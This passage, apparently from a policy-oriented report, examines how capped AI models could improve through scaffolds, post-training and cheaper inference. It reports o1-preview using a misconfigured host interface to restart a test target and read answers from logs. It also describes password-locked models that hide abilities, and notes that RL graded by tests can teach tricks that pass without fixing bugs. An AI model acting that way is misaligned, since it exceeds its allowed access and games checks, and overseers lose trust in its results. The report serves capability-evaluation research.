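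The models also never chose to keep their existing version, although the rules allowed it. If each attempt had used whichever of its three versions did best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), and only five attempts instead of 12 would have ended worse than they started. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test, but comparing a new version with the old one before adopting it is an obvious precaution.

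The first version of a scaffold mattered far more than the revisions. GPT-6 Astra's final scores with scaffolds it built itself were between 92.6 and 97.6, while three weaker models stayed close to zero. When the researchers swapped some scaffolds between models, those built by Sol did not help two weaker models in the same family, and Sol stayed near zero with those built by Claude Sonnet 5. In these games, a poor scaffold could hold back a strong model, but a better one could not give a weak model the ability to work out new rules. This is almost the opposite of the result for questions about beliefs, where code could handle most of the task.

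Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, are more optimistic about games. They compared scaffold search with simpler methods using a similar amount of inference and feedback, and scaffold search did 80% better on ARC-AGI-3. But as Lehmann and Vahdati point out, the scaffold adapted to each game during the evaluation. The result therefore supports running a search on the task at hand when that task gives detailed feedback, but it does not show that a finished scaffold works on new games. The study also found little average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks.

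### Whether the loop can feed itself

A coding agent that improves its own code should in principle also get better at making further improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing agents that modified themselves with a setup in which the original agent wrote every change. The final score with self-modification was 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks, compared with 39.0% and 28.0% when the original agent wrote every change. Self-modifying agents also produced working new versions more often, 51% of the time compared with 33%.

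This is evidence of feedback, but it has weaknesses. The comparison holds the number of rounds fixed but not the spending. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench Verified, compared with $10,000 for the version without self-modification. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so chance could explain part of the difference in performance.

Feedback can also speed up a search without raising its limit. Suppose better software could add at most 30 points to a model's score, and each round closes 5% of the remaining gap. After 20 rounds, the gain is 30 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 19 points. If self-improvement makes each round twice as effective, the gain is about 26 points, but the limit is still 30. For the loop to keep accelerating, a better scaffold would have to raise that limit too, perhaps by letting the agent build tools it could not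 build before. None of these experiments ran long enough to show that.

New scaffolds seem to help less when the starting score is already high. Ding and colleagues found no gain when Opus 4.8 tried to improve its own scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, although several weaker models gained 8 to 33 points on the same benchmark. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the gain depended strongly on how many questions the model got wrong beforehand. Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 0.76, and scaffolds added only 0.11 on average and lowered its score in 9 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks.

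But a search can also stall while many faults remain. Opus 5's self-built scaffolds averaged about 40 on Lehmann and Vahdati's held-out games at the higher effort level, while a scaffold developed with human guidance reached 100 with the same model and effort. Its developers had used all the public games to choose between versions, so the comparison favors their scaffold, but a gap of about 60 points still leaves many improvements for a better search to find.

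Noise in the scores is one reason improvement stalls. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished scaffold ten times on the same 20 games, and its score had a standard deviation of 4 points. If a parent scaffold and its child both vary that much, a child that is truly 2 points better will get the higher score only about 64% of the time. With five games instead of 20, the noise would roughly double and the figure would fall to about 57%. Early improvements are big enough to see, but later ones can be too small to distinguish from noise. More testing would help, but evaluating every version in their study ten times would have cost about $145,000.

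Later systems try to improve the search itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own archive or selection rule. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that produces their changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

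Longer searches have had mixed results. Lehmann and Vahdati cite one in which an agent completed 39 of 40 updates while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points. In another, gains carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. That search limited the size of each edit and used acceptance rules that allowed for noise and cost.

On this evidence, a loop around fixed weights is more likely to level off than to accelerate, though better testing could let it improve considerably more first. The largest boost to such searches so far has come from outside the loop, through better coding agents. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when these agents became good enough to propose the changes. Part of that improvement came from newly trained models, which a cap on training would rule out.

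## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an unchanged pretrained model

If a cap forbids new pretraining but allows post-training, developers can change a model's weights as well as its scaffold. In an early METR test, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% in one scaffold, which suggested that post-training could matter more than better software. Developers have since put far more computation into post-training.

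### How further training works, and who can do it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and a good answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Pretraining uses the same kind of objective on far more text. The invoicing shop could fine-tune a model on a few hundred old bug reports, each paired with the fix its programmers wrote. This method requires a person or another model that can already produce good answers.

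Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adapters, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoid most of this by freezing a weight matrix W and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. People can therefore fine-tune a much larger model on the same hardware, though a small adapter can't learn as much new material as the full set of weights.

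Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no example answers, only a way to test them. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one a reward rᵢ, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The shop could use its test suite as the reward, but a model trained this way might also learn tricks that pass the tests without fixing the bug.

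A developer can use all these methods on its own models. Customers of a closed model can use only what the developer's interface offers, which usually means uploading examples or a grader and then using a tuned copy on the developer's servers. The developer can screen their data or withdraw the service. Anyone with open weights can use every method, within the limits of their hardware, data and skill, and nobody can take the weights back.

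### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1 and V3.2

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed records of what it did with one pretrained model. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after pretraining the underlying V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, including 5,000 for post-training. At the report's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost about $5.6 million, including $10,000 for post-training.

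In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same pretrained model, V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first, R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests, and whether the reasoning was in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also became much longer during training, so part of the gain comes from more computation at inference.

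R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write solutions, kept the correct ones, and added other material, for a total of about 800,000 examples. It then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on these examples and applied reinforcement learning again.

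| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

All three models share their pretraining. The comparison with V3 is more informative than the headline rise from 15.6%, because V3's ordinary post-training had already raised the AIME score to 39.2%, more than a third of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score. But DeepSeek had also used an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so the table probably understates what reasoning training added.

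The gains were largest where answers were easy to check. R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Scores on obscure facts rose by only about 5 points, probably because practice at reasoning teaches a model few new facts.

DeepSeek reports that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, including training R1-Zero and creating the fine-tuning data. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used for V3, well below Epoch AI's earlier estimate that R1's reasoning training took 20% as much compute as pretraining. The figures exclude salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on smaller models, so a newcomer would have to spend more.

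Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples reproduced most of the gains from the earlier reinforcement learning. The model scored 78.1% on AIME after this fine-tuning and before its final reinforcement learning. Once one group has paid for reinforcement learning, others can reproduce much of the improvement cheaply if they can get the trained model's outputs.

DeepSeek says its May 2025 update to R1, R1-0528, used the same V3-Base with more post-training. The update raised the score on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 87.5%, while the average number of tokens per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000. Later versions included new pretraining. DeepSeek-V3.1 added about 840 billion tokens, mainly to handle longer documents, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports another 946 billion. Together these are about 12% of the original 14.8 trillion, so V3.2 would not strictly count as an improvement without new pretraining.

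Some evidence suggests that the last 946 billion tokens did little by themselves to raise scores. DeepSeek added them to introduce a less compute-intensive form of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens. It then gave the new model the same post-training as its predecessor, and the two performed about equally on standard benchmarks and in human preference ratings. This comparison doesn't rule out that the extra pretraining made the model a better starting point for the heavier post-training that came next.

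Post-training for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics and the use of software tools, and fine-tuned a single model on their outputs. That model was slightly weaker than the specialists until further reinforcement learning brought it to their level. The training tasks for agents included over 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5. A variant allowed to reason at greater length reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year earlier, V3 had solved 39% of problems in a high-school competition.

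Progress at this rate was possible partly because developers had been spending so little on post-training. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that tripling post-training spending adds little to the total budget when post-training is 1% of it, but nearly triples the total once post-training rivals pretraining. Epoch AI expected the then-current growth rates to last not much more than another year.

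### Grok 4.6 and the training in between

A 2026 release shows how hard it can be to tell post-training from pretraining. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 five weeks later at the same price per token. The table compares the two models at high reasoning effort, using scores from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
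|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| APEX-Agents (professional office work) | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| CursorBench (code editing) | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software tasks) | 29.4% | 31.9% |

Outside companies ran all five tests, although one of them, Cursor, also helped develop the model. On GDPval-AA, which compares work products in pairs, Grok 4.6 leads Grok 4.5 by 227 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 79% of comparisons between the two.

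Some of the new training was clearly post-training. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write new fine-tuning examples in several scaffolds, filtered the examples with other models, and then applied reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks. But SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a "longer supplemental training run" before those stages, with model-written reasoning data and engineering text. That run used data from as late as June 2026, whereas the pretraining data end in January. SpaceXAI gives no separate scores for the stages, so the gains of 2 to 12 points are an upper limit on what post-training alone contributed.

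Many developers now have such an intermediate stage, often called mid-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts everything after most of pretraining as post-training, including this stage. By that definition, post-training raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 between two versions. A rule against "new pretraining" would need to state whether it covers mid-training, because a company could train on a great deal of new text during that stage.

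### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Interconnects compares a pretrained model to a racing car's chassis and engine, which a Formula 1 team keeps all season while it improves everything else. On this view, post-training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already put into the weights. If that is right, the pretrained model limits how much post-training can improve performance.

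The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model was given many attempts, up to hundreds per problem. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

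Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 3% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and solves the second 92% of the time, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where training moved many problems towards a 100% success rate but also increased the number at zero.

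Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one sound solution. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced similar ones.

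Even if this ceiling is real, the trained models were well below it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better training method could therefore raise that score a lot without adding any new solutions.

If training only makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling should do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this. Its method samples whole answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is 4, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature, which makes each token choice more predictable, has a different effect. For example, one opening might lead to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another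 to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature favours the second opening because 0.6² is greater than 0.4², whereas sampling whole answers favours the first because 0.4² is greater than 3 × 0.2².

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text, and the software repeatedly picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software always keeps a rewrite that raises the probability enough and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. On average, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

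| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model with Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On MATH-500, the sampling method recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%, which means much of the apparent learning came from making the base model's output less random. Later, in *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) focused the rewriting on points where the model was uncertain. They reached 75.8% with the same model, and their method ran up to 12.6 times faster across their tests.

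Karan and Du's sampling method does much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's method gave the base model no consistent improvement over choosing the most likely token at each step. One reason may be the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. With their method, 22% of the base model's responses contained no final answer, up from 12% with ordinary sampling.

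Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the full gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain alone. Using the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement recovered only about half.

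The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else had made a few decisions for it. Those decisions still had to come from training, so the gain was more than elicitation. The mixed system also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly taught a small model to format its answers reliably, and that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. In another test, the base model had 64 attempts at each of 29 GSM8K problems that the model got right only after training, and it solved all 29. These problems are easy by current standards, so the result can't rule out new abilities on harder ones.

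The strongest evidence for new ability comes from longer and more varied training. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, especially unfamiliar logic puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed on every attempt. On several mathematics benchmarks, where the starting model was already strong, training added little when the models were given many attempts at each problem. This suggests that earlier studies may have found no new ability partly because they trained briefly and tested on subjects that pretraining had covered well.

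Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has difficulty producing further gains. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage (the reward minus that average) is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so the hardest problems contribute almost nothing to training.

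To address this, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher model, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Post-training can therefore exceed the limit Yue and colleagues measured, but the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model expands what a model can solve.

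*Select and Improve* (2026) separates the two effects in an artificial setting where each problem suited either forward or backward reasoning. Through reinforcement learning, models that had seen only one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems but did not invent the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50% to 60%. A model that had seen both strategies learned when to use each.

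Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3. This would almost certainly look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, but like better reliability in a test with 100,000. For a user without a verifier, "new ability" is the more accurate description.

Because errors compound over many steps, greater reliability can also produce new abilities on longer tasks. If nothing catches the errors, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from about 1% to 67%, even though the model could already do every step. The evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills reliable is therefore less reassuring for a capped model than it sounds, although a model that lacks a necessary idea or fact will still fail.

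### Recovering abilities that training has hidden

Researchers normally don't know the full extent of a model's abilities, so they can't tell whether elicitation has brought out all of them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

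Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to unlock the better behaviour. Training on one kind of task could also unlock it on others, even those locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, though it was less dependable. This is consistent with the fact that a group of attempts provides nothing to reward if they all fail, as happens when a locked model never shows the better behaviour.

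These results make fine-tuning one of the better ways to check for hidden abilities, and suggest that testing with prompts alone could miss a lot. But they depend on a lock that training had added recently, and perhaps shallowly. Abilities that a model has never displayed may be harder to bring out, and if a hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations, they won't be able to write the best ones.

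Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as capable as they could in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity, because anyone would be able to fine-tune the released models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the security tasks. The tuned model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

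This is a much better basis for a release decision than testing the model as shipped. OpenAI's researchers also had more expertise and better training software than most people who would download the weights. But the result is a lower bound on what the weights could eventually do. Outsiders have since had over a year to find better data, scaffolds and training methods, and OpenAI can't recall the model.

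### What outsiders have gained from open weights

In an early demonstration, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on its 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and reports that they outperformed the original developers' instruction-tuned versions. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Three passes with the 32-billion-weight model take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 1,700 chip-hours on H800s running at 40% of their peak speed, or $3,500 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The low price depends on already having R1's solutions, which cost far more to produce.

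In a 2026 experiment, university researchers Cai and colleagues further trained five models. Four were finished releases rather than bare pretrained models, including Qwen3-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned. The training raised every model's average score, both with one attempt and with 256. In each of three rounds, the researchers selected only 20 problems for worked solutions to use as teaching material.

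Most of the expense was computation. To find the right problems, the researchers gave the model up to 768 attempts at each one and repeated the search in each of the three rounds. For 1,000 problems, that could mean more than 2 million attempts, not counting the reinforcement learning itself. This is affordable for a small model with short answers, but would be very expensive for a frontier model working on tasks that take hours.

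The gain was also shown only in mathematics, the subject of both the training data and all three test sets. Training on one subject can even worsen performance on others. When Karan and Du tested Phi-3.5-mini after reinforcement learning on mathematics, its MATH-500 score had barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.6%, while its score on HumanEval, a coding test, had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4%. Lowering the sampling temperature of the original model, without further training, raised its HumanEval score to 58.5%.

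## How far a capped model's capability could rise

Anyone with Phi-3.5-mini's weights could have lowered its sampling temperature from the start. Researchers disagree about how much unused ability of this kind, which many call an overhang, remains in current frontier models. People could still look for it under a cap on training, and would probably try much harder than they do now.

### The dispute over unused ability

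Some researchers think that nobody has drawn out the full capability of any recent model, and that nobody can put an upper limit on what one could do. For example, no existing test could disprove the claim that today's best AIs could automate 95% of the tasks in AI research, given four years of work by a strong team and a tenth of the pretraining compute, though most people would probably reject it. A convincing test would need many groups to try many methods on one model for years. Developers have little reason to do that, because they replace the pretrained model about once a year and the flagship version built on it every few months. Their goals also change. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly wanted better chatbots, and since then they have mostly wanted coding agents.

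On this view, the last models whose capabilities people elicited thoroughly were small and old. Thousands of researchers spent years finding uses for ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018. No frontier model since then has had as much attention for as long.

Reasoning models are good evidence that a capped model could improve much more than past progress suggests. The public had none until late 2024, and then DeepSeek doubled V3's score on a mathematics competition without new pretraining. Anyone who had estimated earlier what a model like V3 could do, without anticipating this method, would have guessed much too low. Other methods may exist that nobody has looked for, because training the next model is still a better investment. Chip makers moved to processors with several cores only when it became expensive to keep making single cores faster. If a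 ban on training new models similarly pushed AI developers to look for other methods, progress in elicitation before the ban would be a poor guide to progress after it.

Other researchers think the number of easy gains available has shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a developer that trains heavily on one kind of task has already found much of what the weights can do on it, at least with the inference budget used in training. METR's early work with GPT-4 fits this view, since OpenAI's post-training added 25 points and METR's scaffold only 8. Many failures in daily use also look like shallow reasoning about unfamiliar code, which a scaffold can't obviously fix. Special prompts that do help often work on only one task and take skill to write, so some of the gain comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

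These researchers make an exception for messy work whose results are hard to check, such as running a small business or operating websites through a browser. Developers have trained models less on such tasks, and agents make errors on them that are less common in coding. Evaluators can estimate how much capability is missing by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could do messy tasks as well as the tasks it trained on. If an agent reliably completes ten-hour programming jobs but only one-hour jobs in a browser, a cautious evaluator would treat it as capable of ten-hour browser jobs.

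The rule is useful because it replaces an unknown quantity with one that evaluators can measure. But it sets no upper bound on how much the model could improve at programming itself, and it fails if some messy task suits the model better than programming does.

The same side has estimated that very heavy spending on inference might be worth six to twelve months of progress. AISI's cyber results allow a rough check. Giving one model 20 times as many tokens made its time horizon six times as long, which is about 2.6 doublings. That equals about ten months of progress if the best models' horizons double every four months, and about 18 months if they double every seven. The estimate therefore looks reasonable or a little low, although AISI's small starting budget had held the model back, so part of the gain came from lifting that limit.

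The evidence from scaffolds mostly fits the sceptics' view. In coding, where developers train most, switching between well-made scaffolds usually changes the score by a few points. The largest gains came on unfamiliar tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they were large enough to cast some doubt on the sceptics' view. Two ordinary settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and OpenAI had found the original score puzzling.

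One way to settle more of the dispute would be to apply today's methods to the best model of a year ago and see whether it matches today's models. Something similar happened in coding in late 2024, when the best outside agents beat newer models that ran in a simple scaffold, but that lead later shrank. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra's later scores, though this was on the public games and in a scaffold made for them. These cases show that a year-old model can catch up on a particular benchmark, but they are weak evidence that it can do so across ordinary work.

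### Whether early work on agents reduces later jumps

One argument made in 2023 for developing agents sooner was that developers could make the easy improvements while models were still weak. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in the software that turns a model into an agent, and that software mattered a lot, models would have unused ability. A small later investment could then raise performance suddenly, perhaps when models were already dangerous.

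By the argument's rough estimate, work on agents that brings powerful AI one day closer might slow later progress by half a day, because those improvements are no longer there to find. Anything from zero to 0.9 of a day seemed plausible. A later day is also worth more than a present one, since researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments are more attentive. If it is worth twice as much, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. Early work on agents then neither helps nor harms overall, and the case for it depends on other benefits.

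One such benefit was that an agent works in steps people can read, so a weak model in a good scaffold might be safer than a strong model that reaches the same level alone. On this argument, agents would become about as useful as people before they showed serious reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend). That now looks wrong. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes a 2024 security test in which a fault had stopped the target system from starting. The model, o1-preview, found a badly configured control interface on the test's host machine, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from the logs. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign, and people could follow each step afterwards, but the agent did this while it was still far from human level.

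Capped models still seem able to improve suddenly when developers find ways to use their unused abilities, but the room for improvement differs by field. Anthropic and OpenAI now develop their models and coding agents together, so a cap imposed today would probably leave less unused coding ability than one imposed in 2023. Sudden improvement is still possible in fields where nobody has built a serious agent.

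### Three kinds of cap

The tightest cap would freeze both the weights and the scaffold. Users could still write clearer requests, run the agent for longer and make more attempts, and all of this would get cheaper as chips improved. These gains end when the agent stops making use of extra tokens, or when nobody can tell which of its answers is right. The frozen scaffold may also keep capability low. Astra scored far lower in ARC Prize's standard scaffold even though those runs cost more, so the lower score was evidently not due to a lack of spending.

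A freeze on scaffolds would be hard to enforce. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, so anyone who can call a model directly can write a replacement. An agent in an approved scaffold can also write its own tools if it has a command line, as Opus 5 did on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and an agent with access to its own model could write a new scaffold for it. To prevent this, a company would have to offer the model only through its own product and restrict the programs the model's tools can run, which would make the model much less useful for legitimate work.

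If a cap freezes only a model's weights, people can still improve everything around them. Better scaffolds would probably help little with ordinary coding and more in unfamiliar fields, though automated searches for better scaffolds have tended to stall or overfit.

The gains least likely to level off under this cap come from information and programs that accumulate outside the model. The invoicing shop's agent could keep every past fix, every test that caught a mistake, and notes on how the shop's systems fit together. In its fifth year, it might find in a file something that took hours of searching in its first year. The evidence so far suggests this growth could be slow. Lee and colleagues gave their models a huge collection of solved mathematics problems, but even that added less than five points on average. The weights still determine whether the model identifies which note applies,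 and whether it can take a necessary step that no note contains.

A cap that forbids new pretraining but allows post-training leaves much more room for improvement than one that freezes the weights, as DeepSeek's record shows. Under such a cap, a developer can also run a slow scaffold that uses a lot of compute, keep the successful results, and fine-tune the model on them until it gets similar results with little compute. The developer can then put the improved model back into the scaffold and repeat the process on harder tasks. DeepSeek did part of this when it made R1.

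Post-training only slowly improves some things, such as knowledge of obscure facts and success on problems the model never solves. Spending on post-training also can't keep growing as fast as it did when it was 1% of the budget. The pretrained model must also set some limit, as Lifland and colleagues argued for GPT-2, but nobody has found that limit for a recent model.

To be effective, such a cap would also have to cover mid-training. A government that wanted to stop progress altogether would have to restrict pretraining, post-training, scaffolds and inference separately, because if it restricted only some of them, developers would put more effort into the rest.

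### An illustration with cheaper computing

Suppose that nobody improves a frozen model or its scaffold, but the cost of serving it falls threefold a year. Someone who spends the same amount each year can then triple the token budget. If the time horizon grows as the budget to the power 0.6, as AISI's two cyber measurements suggest, the horizon grows each year by a factor of:

3^0.6 ≈ 1.93

It therefore nearly doubles every year. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the threefold fall and the steady exponent are both assumptions. The table starts from AISI's estimate for one model, a horizon of 4 hours with 50 million tokens, and changes one assumption at a time.

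| Assumption | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall threefold a year, exponent 0.6 | 7.7 hours | 29 hours | 108 hours |
| Costs fall only twofold a year | 6.1 hours | 14 hours | 32 hours |
| Exponent is only 0.3 | 5.6 hours | 11 hours | 21 hours |
| Agent stops improving at 200 million tokens | 7.7 hours | 9.2 hours | 9.2 hours |

With the original assumptions, the horizon reaches almost three working weeks after five years, on a budget of about 12 billion tokens. That horizon is far outside the range of the data, since AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. A plateau like the one in the last row seems quite likely at some point, and HealthBench showed one early. Fresh starts or a better scaffold might move the plateau, but this illustration keeps the scaffold fixed.

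The exponent also comes from tasks in which the target system shows the agent whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers helped much less when AISI did not mark them. Extra tokens may help very little if the task is to choose a research direction and nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good.

Cheaper tokens are not necessarily faster, either. Suppose the model writes 1% of the tokens as new text, at 100 tokens per second, and the rest are earlier text that it rereads. Writing then takes about 80 minutes with a budget of 50 million tokens and two weeks with 12 billion. Splitting the work among several agents would help only where the parts don't depend on one another.

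The illustration could also be too low. It leaves out better tools and memory, which can raise a score suddenly rather than by a steady factor each year. It can't simply be multiplied by SaferAI's forecast of a tenfold yearly gain, which is measured in training compute and involves a lot of guesswork.

Researchers can measure now how far the curve continues by running the model with the token budget that will be affordable in five years. If the price falls threefold each year, the same money will then buy a budget 243 times as large. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a run with the larger budget should cost roughly $2,400 to $15,000 at today's prices, which a government or a large company can afford. It would make sense to run this test before halting AI at some level for five years, using tasks long enough to show a difference.

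### How evaluators allow for later improvement

A larger budget is only one way a model can improve after its evaluation. METR has published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without first doing all of that work. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set and a test set, gives the model basic fine-tuning and the best available tools, and reads the records of failed attempts on the development set to find out why they failed.

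METR treats failures differently depending on how easy they look to fix. A spurious failure is one that a bug fix, a little training or a small scaffold change would remove on almost any task. For example, the shop's agent might submit its fix without running the tests, even though it has plenty of tokens left. The evaluator has to correct all such failures, including those that first appear on the test set, or count the runs as successes. A real failure has no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to fix these on the development set but leaves any that remain on the test set. A third kind is a tradeoff, where a correction for one task could do harm on another. An agent that checks every line may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator may treat a tradeoff as either a spurious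 or a real failure.

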